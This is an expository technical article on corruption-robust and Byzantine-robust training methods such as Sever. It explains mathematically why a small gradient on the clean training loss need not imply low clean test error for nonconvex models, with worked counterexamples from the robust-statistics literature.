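# Why a small gradient on the clean training loss does not guarantee low clean test error

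## What does a corruption-robust training method promise when the loss is nonconvex?

Corruption-robust training methods aim to fit a model well even when part of the training data is wrong. Many models learn from data that strangers supply, and an attacker who controls a small share of it can plant examples that damage the model, which is called data poisoning. Mislabelled records and measurement errors do similar harm. Since about 2016, there have been efficient methods that provably limit the harm, even for models with very many parameters. For neural networks, however, the proofs usually limit only the slope of the loss at the final parameters, not how often the model is wrong.

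### Losses, gradients and stationary points

Training chooses a vector w of d parameters. A loss function assigns each example a number that is large when the model handles that example badly, such as the squared gap between the predicted and true values. The clean empirical loss is the average loss over the uncorrupted training examples. The analysis is about this loss, although nobody can compute it in practice because nobody knows which examples are clean. The population loss, F(w), is the expected loss on a fresh example from the clean data distribution. Users mostly care about the clean test error, which is the share of fresh clean examples that the model gets wrong (for regression, the expected squared error). Classifiers are trained on a loss because the error changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

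The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives at the parameters w. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length, the norm ‖∇F(w)‖, is the rate of that increase. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from w, and it stalls at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Real training only gets near a stationary point, so theorems concern approximately stationary points, where the gradient norm is below a stated small number γ.

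The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss never rises above the line segment joining any two points on its graph, and all its stationary points are global minima. Linear regression has a convex loss. Neural networks have nonconvex losses, which can have many minima at different heights, as well as saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Each minimum has a basin, the set of starting parameters from which gradient descent on the clean loss reaches it.

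The nonconvex guarantee is weak even when all the data are honest. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) recall in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that ordinary distributed gradient descent provably reaches a minimum if the loss is convex and a stationary point if it is not. This has done little harm in practice, since undisturbed training of neural networks tends to end at stationary points that work well. A proof of stationarity does not show that the same will happen when someone interferes with training.

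### The attacker, and why averaging fails

Most of the theory uses the ε-contamination model, where ε is the corruption fraction. An adversary inspects a clean sample of n examples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary ones. The training algorithm receives the result with no indication of which examples were replaced. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, compare this with Huber's older model, in which the adversary only adds outliers and does so without seeing the clean sample. The stronger adversary can also delete examples, so it can remove the rare ones that carry the most information.

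Gradient descent normally uses the plain average of the per-example gradients, which a single bad example can ruin because changing one of n gradients by the vector nv moves the average by v. The obvious alternatives also do poorly in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the coordinate-by-coordinate median and the geometric median can both err by an amount of order ε√d. Discarding extreme points can leave an error of the same order. A typical draw from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lies about √d from the mean, so an attacker can place all εn outliers at that distance in the same direction, and none will look unusually far away. Together they shift the average by about ε√d. For a million parameters and ε = 0.01, that is a shift of 10, while the clean points have a standard deviation of 1 in any direction.

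The outliers can be detected because they share a common direction, and in the example they add roughly εd = 10,000 to the variance along it. A robust gradient estimator exploits this by replacing the plain average with a rule that stays near the clean average despite the corrupted examples. The gradient spread σ is the largest standard deviation of the clean per-example gradients over all directions, and the gradient error Δ is the largest distance between the robust estimate and the true clean gradient. Good estimators achieve Δ of order σ√ε, with no dependence on d.

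No estimator can do better under this assumption alone. Suppose the clean distribution puts a share ε of its mass at distance σ/√ε from the origin, in one direction, and the rest at the origin. Its standard deviation is about σ and its mean is σ√ε. If the adversary replaces the rare points with zeros, the data look exactly like a clean sample from a distribution with mean zero, so no estimator can tell the two cases apart.

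### Sever

The best-known way to turn robust estimation into a general training method comes from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*. Sever wraps around any standard learner:

1. Fit the model to the current set of examples, until the average loss over that set has a gradient norm of at most γ.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient from it.
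3. Stack these centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the total score is below a threshold that depends on σ, stop and return the parameters. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, and drop every example at or above it.
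6. Refit on the remaining examples and repeat.

Outliers can have a large effect on the fitted parameters only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which produces a large singular value. The random cutoff makes the chance of dropping an example proportional to its score. Whenever the total score exceeds the threshold, outliers account for at least half of it, so each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as clean examples. When the filter removes nothing, the remaining gradients have low variance in every direction, so their average is close to the true average.

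Their Theorem 2.1 makes this precise. It assumes a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples that satisfies two conditions at every w in the parameter domain:

- **Bounded spread.** The covariance matrix of the gradients over the good set is at most σ²I, so the standard deviation in any direction is at most σ.
- **Accurate sampling.** The average gradient over the good set is within σ√ε of the population gradient ∇F(w).

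Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the population loss. When the parameters can range over the whole space, this means

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε).

On a bounded domain, the condition covers only directions that stay inside the domain. If σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and the learner converges almost exactly, so that γ is negligible, the gradient bound is about 0.1, up to an unspecified constant in the theorem. Because the bound scales with √ε, making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times less corruption.

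The theorem already concerns the population loss, so under its assumptions a shortage of data cannot explain why a small gradient fails to give a low test error. But the sampling condition requires many examples. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues corrected an error in Sever's sample-size calculation and put the requirement, up to logarithms, at dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴ examples, where L limits how steeply any one example's loss can deviate from the population loss. They also stress that the same good set must work at every w, since the filter might never settle if the set kept changing. For an ordinary image classifier with 11 million parameters, d/ε alone is about a billion at ε = 0.01, while CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, has 50,000 training examples. The guarantee about the clean empirical loss is therefore more realistic for neural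 networks.

### What convexity adds

Theorem 2.1 does not need convexity. Corollary 2.3 in the same paper does, and in return it bounds the loss itself. If F is convex and the domain has radius r, Sever's output has a loss within O((σ√ε + γ)r) of the minimum. The step from one result to the other takes a single line. A convex function lies above its tangent planes, so for the minimiser w*,

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ∇F(w) · (w − w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ · 2r.

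If the loss also curves upward at a rate of at least ξ in every direction (strong convexity), the bound improves to O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ) and no longer depends on the radius.

With a gradient norm of 0.1 and r = 1, the displayed inequality puts the loss within 0.2 of the best possible. With r = 10, it guarantees only that the loss is within 2 of the best possible, while a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss (the usual classification loss) of 2.3. So even the convex guarantee can be nearly useless if the domain is wide. Better algorithms will not fix this in general, because Gao and colleagues prove that an excess loss of order Dσ√ε, where D is the diameter of the domain, is optimal for convex problems up to logarithmic factors.

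The first inequality can fail for a nonconvex loss because the function can fall far below its tangent plane at w. A small gradient at w therefore does not limit how low the loss can be elsewhere. Two local minima, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 5, would both satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2.1.

Sever's experiments are good, but they all used convex models. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on an email spam dataset with 1% corruption. They report a test error of 7.4% with Sever, against 13.4% to 20.5% for the baseline defences and 3% on uncorrupted data. With ridge regression on a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on clean data. The baselines removed points with, for example, a large loss or a gradient far from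 the average, and the attacks used outliers whose scores on those measures were well within the normal range.

At 3% corruption of the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The fitted model classified some outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and they got no score until the filter had removed other outliers and the model had changed. A third round of filtering reduced the error on the troublesome attacks to at most 7.4%.

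The paper presents Sever as suitable for nonconvex models, including neural networks, and Theorem 2.1 covers them. But the experiments tested only problems where a small gradient comes with a low training objective. They are evidence that the filter finds outliers, but they don't show what happens when a model can be stationary and still perform poorly.

### The general form of the guarantee

Much of the later work considers distributed training, in which n workers each send a gradient to a server and up to f of them misbehave. A Byzantine worker may send any vector whatever. A poisoned worker computes its gradients honestly, but on bad data, which makes poisoning a special case. The server applies an aggregation rule A in place of the average. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use a definition that covers a wide range of such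 rules. The rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors g₁, …, gₙ and any subset S of n − f of them,

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · λ,

where ḡ is the average over S and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix over S. The inequality holds for every subset of that size, so it holds for the honest one, whichever that is. In that case λ is the squared spread of the clean gradients at the current parameters, and the gradient error is at most √κ times that spread. The coefficient κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f). With 1% of workers corrupted, √κ is therefore at least about 0.1, the same figure as in the Sever example.

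Stationarity follows by a standard argument. Suppose the clean loss F is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and suppose each step moves by −ηg, where η ≤ 1/L and g is within Δ of ∇F(w). Then

F(w − ηg) ≤ F(w) − (η/2)(‖∇F(w)‖² − Δ²).

As long as the true gradient is longer than Δ, the loss must fall. Summing over T steps shows that the average squared gradient norm is at most 2(F(w₀) − inf F)/(ηT) + Δ². As T grows, the first term goes to zero, leaving Δ². Once the gradient is shorter than Δ, the argument no longer guarantees progress. It also uses nothing about the loss at the point where training settles, except that this loss is at least inf F.

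Two 2026 papers also bound the gradient. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that the average squared gradient norm falls to a floor of order κ(s² + G²)/(1 − κB²), where s² is the variance of the gradient noise and G and B measure how much the honest workers' data differ. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, removes the noise term. They also construct problems on which the floor is unavoidable, so a better analysis of the same algorithms will not remove it. Their bound on the loss requires gradient domination, a condition under which every stationary point is a global minimum. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) weakens the smoothness assumption and bounds the gradient with a floor of 4κζ, where ζ again measures differences between workers.

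The newest of these results, from November 2026, is for Muon, an optimizer that has done well on large language models. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, bound the average gradient norm over the run. Their nonconvex guarantee applies to a set of parameters drawn at random from the run, and they note that it does not extend to the final parameters, which most people would keep. They bound the loss only for star-convex functions, which behave like convex ones along every line to the minimum. In their experiments, an adaptive attack by 5 of 25 workers lowered an image classifier's test accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, a drop that does not correspond to any term in the nonconvex theorem.

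Restricting the attacker to poisoning data also does little to improve the optimization guarantee. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under gradient domination, an attacker who can only corrupt some workers' datasets can force an error of the same order as one who can send arbitrary vectors.

Stronger guarantees exist for nonconvex losses, but they all require extra structure. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, point out that first-order stationary points may be bad solutions, and that finding a global optimum is intractable in general even without corruption. Their method robustly estimates both the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives, which lets it exclude points with strongly downward curvature, saddles in particular. The number of examples it needs grows with d²/ε. In some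 problems, such as recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, every minimum of the clean population loss is global, so excluding these points is enough to recover the answer. In other problems, the method can still return a poor local minimum.

Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026) show in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* how to start in the right basin when the model passes one unknown linear combination of the inputs through a known nonlinear function. They prove that the loss is convex in a region of constant radius around the true parameters, and that a robust spectral method, which estimates a starting direction from the data's second moments, finds a point in that region with error of order ε^(1/4). Robust gradient descent from there reduces the error to order σ√ε. This bounds the distance to the true parameters, a much stronger guarantee than stationarity,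 but the proof requires Gaussian inputs and a single hidden direction.

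## What must hold for a small clean gradient to mean low clean test error?

Three inferences lead from a small clean gradient to a low clean test error:

1. If the clean empirical loss has a small gradient, so does the population loss.
2. If the population loss has a small gradient, its value is close to the minimum.
3. If the population loss is low, the model misclassifies few fresh examples.

Each step from a small clean gradient to low clean test error is valid under a known condition and can fail without it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may still have low clean test error when one of them fails. Something other than the gradient bound must then explain the low error.

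### From the training sample to the population

Write F_S for the clean empirical loss over n examples. At parameters fixed in advance, ∇F_S(w) is an average of n independent vectors with mean ∇F(w), and the law of large numbers brings the two together. But training picks w after looking at the sample, and the attacker may have looked at it too. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap at every w in a region at once:

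‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖ + sup_v ‖∇F(v) − ∇F_S(v)‖.

This holds however w was chosen, so it applies to poisoned training with one correction. An attacker who replaces examples also chooses which clean ones to remove, so the remaining clean examples are no longer an independent sample. But deleting a share ε of a set of vectors with spread σ moves their average by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is of the same order as the gradient error Δ.

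The basic rate for smooth losses comes from Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*. They assume that the per-example gradients have Gaussian-like tails of width τ, that the second derivatives have somewhat heavier but still exponential tails, and that the second derivatives change smoothly with w. If n is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability the gap is at most

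τ√(C d log n / n)

everywhere in a ball around the origin. With τ and C set to 1, a model with a thousand parameters and a million examples has a gap of about 0.12. For the 11-million-parameter image classifier and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 49, and the theorem does not apply anyway because n is too small. Bringing the gap down to 0.1 would take roughly 26 billion images.

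Hu and Wu (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees of Randomized Block Coordinate Descent for Nonconvex Learning*, use a sharper form of the bound. Up to logarithms, it has one term of order d/n and a second that is √(d/n) times the root-mean-square size of the per-example gradients at w. The second term is close to zero for a model that fits nearly every example, but d/n is 220 for the image classifier. Hu and Wu warn that dependence on d can make such bounds vacuous.

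The dependence on d disappears for some models. *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) studies generalized linear models, which pass one linear combination w·x of the inputs through a fixed function. The inputs have norm at most R and the weights have norm at most B. The gradient of each example's loss is a number times the input x, and w affects only that number. The gap then depends on the size of a sum of n inputs with random signs, which is at most about R√n in any dimension. The gap therefore shrinks like 1/√n, with constants that depend on B, R and the smoothness of the function.

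Without smoothness, a dimension-free rate can be impossible. Foster and colleagues prove this for a single ReLU, the function max{t, 0} used in most neural networks, even when all weights and inputs have norm at most 1. In the worst case, the gap between training and test gradients is at least of order √(d/n), until it is as large as the gradients themselves. A ReLU's gradient switches on or off when w·x changes sign, and with enough dimensions the weights can turn it on or off separately for every example.

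The training gradient can be zero while the clean test error is high, as the following example shows. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, all with the label 1, and input t is (e₀ + e_t)/√2, where all inputs share the direction e₀ and only input t has the direction e_t. The loss is max{0, −w·x}, which is zero when the prediction has the right sign. Let w have component +1/√N along e_t for every input in the training sample and −1/√N for every other input. Each training example then has zero loss and zero gradient. If N is 100 times the training sample size n, at least 99% of fresh examples lie outside the sample. The model misclassifies all of these, so its clean test error is at least 99%, and the population gradient has norm at least 0.70, where the maximum possible is 1.

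Foster and colleagues can exclude such cases with a margin condition, which limits the share of examples whose inputs lie nearly at right angles to w, but the resulting rate is slow. In their worked example, where at most a share √γ of the examples has a normalised margin below γ, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/12). This factor is about 0.3 for a million examples and 0.1 for a trillion.

#### Losses with kinks

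A function has no single gradient at a kink, so theorists use its subdifferential, the set of slopes of all the surfaces that touch the function there from below. The small-gradient condition then requires this set to contain a small element. *Failure of uniform laws of large numbers for subdifferentials and beyond* (2025) proves that uniform convergence of subdifferentials can fail for Lipschitz functions (those with bounded slope), even with one parameter.

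Convexity does not guarantee that a small training gradient means a small population gradient either. *Finding a stationary point of a stochastic convex problem* (Areces, Duchi and Sommers, 2026) gives a counterexample with only two parameters. Take infinitely many directions in the plane, each separated from all the others by some angle. Each data point switches each direction on with probability 0.9, independently. Its loss is zero until the parameter vector w extends further than 1 along a direction that is switched on, and from there it rises with slope 1. However large the sample, with probability 1 some direction is off in all n training points. Just past distance 1 along that direction, the training loss is zero and flat, while the population gradient has norm 0.9. The population loss there is still close to zero, so the counterexample does not show that a small training gradient can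 occur with high population loss.

Positive results exist for weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a multiple of ‖w‖². *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2018) shows that the gradients of smoothed versions of the training and population losses agree to within about √(d/n). For generalized linear models, the rate is n^(−1/4) with no dependence on d. A small gradient of the smoothed loss at w shows only that some point near w is almost stationary, not that w itself is. *Subgradient Selection Convergence Implies Uniform Subdifferential Set Convergence* (Ruan, 2024) proves the √(d/n) rate for the subdifferentials of the unsmoothed losses when the loss is a convex function of a smooth function. The loss of a deep ReLU network is in general not weakly convex, so neither result covers it.

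#### Avoiding uniform convergence

Algorithmic stability is the main alternative. It measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes, so it needs no bound over all parameters and can avoid depending on the dimension. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends this approach to nonsmooth nonconvex losses. According to Hu and Wu, useful stability bounds for nonconvex problems typically need very small step sizes or gradient domination. Poisoning makes stability harder to use because an attacker who sees the whole clean sample can respond to a change in one clean example by changing all εn corrupted ones. The bound then has to cover changes to about εn examples instead of one.

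### From a small population gradient to a low population loss

Foster and colleagues state the condition that this inference needs as (α, μ)-gradient domination. For every w in the domain,

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ μ‖∇F(w)‖^α,

where w* minimises the population loss, μ is a positive constant and α lies between 1 and 2. The case α = 2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A convex loss on a domain of radius r satisfies the condition with α = 1 and μ = 2r, which is the one-line argument behind Sever's convex guarantee.

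Their Proposition 1 joins this condition to uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm's output w satisfies

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ 2μ(‖∇F_S(w)‖^α + E sup_v ‖∇F_S(v) − ∇F(v)‖^α + c(log(1/δ)/n)^(α/2)).

Only the population loss has to satisfy gradient domination. The empirical loss can be arbitrarily irregular, provided that its gradients are close to those of the population loss.

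A robust training method leaves a clean gradient of about Δ, which gives an excess loss of order μΔ^α plus sampling terms. Δ is typically of order σ√ε, so the first term is of order μσ√ε for α = 1 and μσ²ε for α = 2. With μ = σ = 1 and 1% corruption (ε = 0.01), these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

For α = 2 the same floor also follows from the descent inequality of the previous section, if Δ there measures the distance from the robust estimate to the population gradient. Gradient domination says that ‖∇F(w)‖² is at least (F(w) − F(w*))/μ. If E_t is the excess loss after t steps, then

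E_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η/(2μ))E_t + ηΔ²/2,

and the excess loss falls geometrically until it reaches μΔ². This bounds the final parameters, which the general nonconvex theorems do not. The literature on gradient descent with systematically wrong gradients has the same picture. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, quantify how the size of the bias limits the attainable accuracy, and *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) derives a similar floor under weaker assumptions about the bias.

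#### A saturated sigmoid

The sigmoid function s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Consider a model with one weight that predicts s(wx), trained with the squared loss (s(wx) − y)² on the example x = 1, y = 1. At w = −10 the prediction is about 0.000045. The loss is about 0.9999, almost the largest possible value, and the gradient has size

2(1 − s(−10)) · s(−10)(1 − s(−10)) ≈ 0.00009.

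This point passes any realistic test for approximate stationarity, although the loss has no exact stationary point. Gradient descent with step size 1 and no gradient error would escape, but only after about 11,000 steps. With a gradient error of 0.1, a thousand times the size of the true gradient, the robust estimate may point in the wrong direction.

The example does not contradict the theory, because gradient domination holds here with a very large constant. The argument for generalized linear models is short. Suppose the labels follow the model on average, so that E[y | x] = s(w*·x). The excess loss is then the average of (s(w·x) − s(w*·x))². Let the slope of s lie between c and C on the relevant range. Because s is increasing,

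∇F(w) · (w − w*) ≥ (2c/C)(F(w) − F(w*)).

The left side is at most 2B‖∇F(w)‖, so gradient domination holds with α = 1 and μ = BC/c. For the sigmoid, c is about e^(−BR). If B = R = 1, then μ is about 1.3, and a clean population gradient norm of 0.1 limits the excess loss to about 0.13. If B = 10, then μ is about 55,000, and the same gradient norm gives a bound of about 5,500, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

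For the same model, Mei and colleagues prove that the empirical loss has a single local minimum in the ball and that gradient descent approaches it exponentially fast, given enough examples and inputs that vary in every direction. But their constants depend on the ball's radius, so a large ball can still contain a long flat stretch like the one at w = −10.

#### A network with zero weights

The smallest two-layer network has one weight per layer and computes f(x) = abx. Its squared loss (abx − y)² has partial derivatives 2bx(abx − y) and 2ax(abx − y), which are both zero at a = b = 0 for any data. For x = y = 1, the loss there is 1 and the minimum is 0, so gradient domination fails for every μ. Within 0.05 of the origin, the gradient norm is at most about 0.1, but the loss is at least 0.997.

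The origin is a saddle here, with curvature −2 along the line a = b, so methods that use second derivatives can detect it. With a third layer, f(x) = abcx, both the gradient and the second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the point passes a second-order test despite having a loss of 1.

#### Benign landscapes

A weaker condition than gradient domination is often enough if the algorithm can escape saddles. Theorists call a landscape benign if every local minimum is global and every other stationary point has a direction of strictly negative curvature. For smooth losses, this property carries over from the population loss to the empirical loss. Mei and colleagues prove that if the population loss has no degenerate stationary points, then with enough data its stationary points match those of the empirical loss one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. This match includes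 bad minima, so more data will not remove a poor nondegenerate local minimum of the population loss.

When a loss has kinks, a benign population landscape may not transfer to the empirical loss. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) studies robust phase retrieval, which recovers a vector x* from measurements (a·x*)² using the absolute error as the loss. The population landscape is benign, but in any fixed dimension of at least 4, the empirical loss has a false local minimum with a probability that stays above 0.136 as the sample grows. These minima form near the saddles of the population loss. A one-dimensional analogue is −t² + m|t|, where m is the average of n random numbers with mean zero. The term m|t| shrinks as n grows, but whenever m is positive, it is larger than t² for small nonzero t, so there is a local minimum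 at zero. At every sample size, m is positive half the time.

The amount of corruption can also determine whether stationary points are good. Some robust estimators of a mean reweight the data to minimize the largest variance in any direction, which is a nonconvex problem. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, prove that every stationary point of this problem is within a factor (1 − ε)²/(1 − 3ε)² of the optimum when the corrupted fraction ε is below 1/3. The factor is 1.7 at 10% corruption and 49 at 30%, and there is no bound once ε reaches 1/3. In the analogous problem for linear regression, stationary points can be arbitrarily bad even as ε goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues still solve the regression problem efficiently by following a direction other than the gradient.

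#### Which models satisfy the condition

Foster and colleagues list networks with one hidden layer, residual networks with linear activations, matrix factorization and phase retrieval among the settings with gradient domination. They add that it sometimes holds only locally, and usually only under assumptions about the data. A local version helps only if training starts inside the region where it holds and stays there. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (Li and Liu, 2021) uses the condition to bound the population gradient for losses that compare pairs of examples, as in ranking. Once n exceeds a multiple of d/μ̃², the population gradient is at most twice the empirical one plus terms that shrink with n and do not depend on d. Here μ̃ is the paper's Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant, which is larger when the condition is stronger. None of these results covers the deep nonlinear networks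 that people train in practice.

### From a low loss to few mistakes

The training loss is only a surrogate for the number of mistakes, but a low average loss implies few mistakes if the loss on every mistake is at least some fixed amount. With the cross-entropy loss, a model that prefers a wrong class gives the right class a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that example is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The clean test error is therefore at most F(w)/0.69, where F(w) is the population loss. A population loss of 0.05 guarantees an error of at most about 7%, while a loss of 0.2 guarantees only that the error is at most 29%.

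The guarantee requires a low loss, but gradient domination bounds only how far the loss is above its minimum. If the labels are noisy or the model is too simple, that minimum may be high, so a small gradient doesn't imply a low loss. Loss and error can also rank models differently. A binary classifier that assigns probability 0.51 to the correct label on every example has a loss of 0.67 and an error of 0%. One that assigns probability 1 to the correct label on 99% of examples and e^(−20) on the rest has a lower loss, 0.2, but a higher error, 1%.

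Some surrogate losses can be arbitrarily small on a misclassified example. In the construction above, the ReLU loss on each misclassified example is only 1/√(2N). With N = 1,000,000, the population loss is below 0.001 even though the error is 99%.

Even the global minimum of a convex surrogate loss can be a poor classifier. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proves this for halfspaces, which classify x by the sign of w·x. The proof uses Gaussian inputs labelled by a halfspace, with some labels far from the origin flipped. For every convex nondecreasing loss, the minimiser then has an error of at least order opt·√(log(1/opt)), where opt is the error of the best halfspace. Heavier tails make the error worse, up to order opt^(1−1/s) for densities that fall off like a power of the distance, where a larger s means lighter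 tails. For opt = 1% and s = 3, this is about 4.6%, before constants. A convex loss keeps rising at least linearly as a mistake gets worse, so a few distant wrong labels can strongly affect the solution. The gradient at the minimiser is exactly zero and the population loss is as low as it can be, so only the step from low loss to low classification error fails.

### A nonconvex problem where all three inferences hold

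The same paper gives a positive result for a nonconvex loss. An adversary may choose the labels, but some halfspace w* still agrees with all but a share opt of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues minimise

L(w) = E[s(−y(w·x)/(h‖w‖))],

where s is the sigmoid and h sets how sharply it rises. The loss of any one example never exceeds 1, so a distant wrong label has limited influence. The algorithm is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, rescaling w to length 1 after each step. It draws a fresh example every time, so the gradient bound applies directly to the population loss and needs no uniform convergence.

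By their central lemma, if opt is at most a small constant times h, the gradient norm exceeds a fixed constant whenever the angle between w and w* is larger than a multiple of h and smaller than 180° minus the same multiple. In the plane that contains w and w*, the correctly labelled examples near the current boundary pull w towards w* with a force of constant size, while the mislabelled ones pull it back with a force of at most order √(opt/h). A smaller h makes the sigmoid sharper and locates the boundary more precisely, but it also gives more weight to the examples next to the boundary, which may all be mislabelled. The best choice of h is therefore a constant multiple of opt.

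A point with a small gradient must then be close to w* or to −w*, and −w* misclassifies almost every example. A small gradient does not distinguish the two cases, so the algorithm keeps a list of candidates and compares their error rates on a small extra sample. It also tries a range of values for h, because opt is unknown. With about d/ε₀⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, it returns a halfspace with error O(opt) + ε₀, where ε₀ is the desired accuracy.

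The proof relies on these assumptions about the inputs, which have zero mean and equal variance in all directions:

- In every two-dimensional projection, the density is at least 1/U within distance R of the origin. This guarantees enough correctly labelled examples near any candidate boundary to produce a pull.
- The density in those projections is at most U and falls off fast enough with distance. This limits the pull of the mislabelled examples, and it makes the disagreement between two halfspaces proportional to the angle between them, which turns a small angle into a low error.

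Gaussian and other log-concave distributions qualify, as do many with heavier tails. But the lemma's explicit constants are tiny. For Gaussian inputs, the lemma excludes a range of angles only if fewer than about one label in four billion is wrong and the gradient is below about 0.002. The true thresholds are probably much looser, but the lemma does not establish them.

This result also assumes that the adversary controls only the labels. An adversary who can add inputs too can place many mislabelled points next to the boundary, and the density bound that limits their influence no longer holds.

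## How much can models that fit the same clean data differ in test error?

The halfspace lemma has no counterpart for deep networks, whose clean losses have bad stationary points. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained the same image classifier twice from the same kind of initial weights. Both versions classified every clean training image correctly, but one had a clean test error of 2.9% and the other 71.8%. Ordinary training almost never produces the bad version, and the reasons affect what an attacker can achieve.

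### Bad minima in theory

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, study a problem that a linear classifier could solve. The labels y are 1 or −1, and some vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example. They train a two-layer ReLU network with 2k units,

f(x) = Σᵢ max{0, wᵢ·x} − Σᵢ max{0, uᵢ·x},

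on the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}, which is zero and flat once the output has the right sign and a size above 1. Their Theorem 7 shows that for every such training set, the clean empirical loss has a local minimum with zero gradient and a loss above 1/2, although the global minimum is zero.

The construction switches off every unit for at least half of the examples. If at least half have the label −1, we can set every wᵢ to (4/k)w* and every uᵢ to (2/k)w*. All the units are then on for an example with the label 1, which gets an output of 2w*·x ≥ 2 and a loss of zero. All the units are off for an example with the label −1, which gets an output of 0 and a loss of 1. A small change to the weights keeps the first group's outputs at 1 or more and the second group's units off, so the loss is constant around this point. If most labels are 1, the same construction works with the signs reversed.

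More data would not help here, because fresh examples satisfy the same condition. The population gradient is therefore also zero, while the population loss is at least the share of the class with no active units. The second inference, from a small population gradient to a low population loss, fails.

This classifier is better than its high loss suggests, since a decision threshold of 1 instead of 0 would separate the two classes. In other cases, no threshold can recover the labels. For example, if the inputs are the d coordinate vectors, weights with only negative components turn off every unit on every example, so the output is always 0.

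Training can end at minima of this kind. Brutzkus and colleagues analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one or a few randomly chosen examples, on d coordinate vectors that all have the label 1. The network never fits an example if none of the k units with positive output weights is on for it at the start, which happens with probability 2^(−k). For d = 1,000, their Theorem 8 implies that SGD gets stuck with probability at least 99% if k is at most 7, and reaches a global minimum with probability at least 99% if k is at least 18. With k = 7, about eight of the thousand examples are never fitted on average, so the loss is only about 0.008.

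Leaky ReLUs, which keep a small positive slope for negative inputs, remove the bad local minima. No unit is ever fully off, so every example with a positive loss moves the weights towards a solution. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that every stationary point is then a global minimum.

Global minima of the training loss can also have high test error. With k ≥ 2⌈n/(2d − 2)⌉, the network can fit any labels on almost any n inputs. If n counts both the training and test examples, the network can therefore fit the true labels on the training examples and wrong labels on the test examples. For 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples in 784 dimensions, 12 hidden units are enough. After doubling the weights, every training example has an output of size 2, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, but the network gets every test example wrong.

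SGD does not find these solutions in this setting. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that with leaky ReLUs and a fixed step size, it reaches a global minimum whose clean test error is at most of order ‖w*‖² log n / n, however wide the network is. Their proof bounds the number of steps that change the weights. The final network therefore depends on at most that many examples, and because it classifies the remaining examples correctly, they serve as a test set. The proof relies on the path SGD takes from a small random initialization, so it does not apply to an arbitrary stationary point.

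### Bad minima in real networks

The first experiments to produce such models on purpose used mislabelled data. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, minimised the average loss on a clean set plus a weighted average loss on an attack set, in which every image had a wrong label. A large network can fit both sets. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), they used 512 clean images, kept the remaining training images for the attack set, and trained a small network with 3,781 parameters. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with about half a million parameters on 10,000 clean images and up to 40,000 mislabelled ones.

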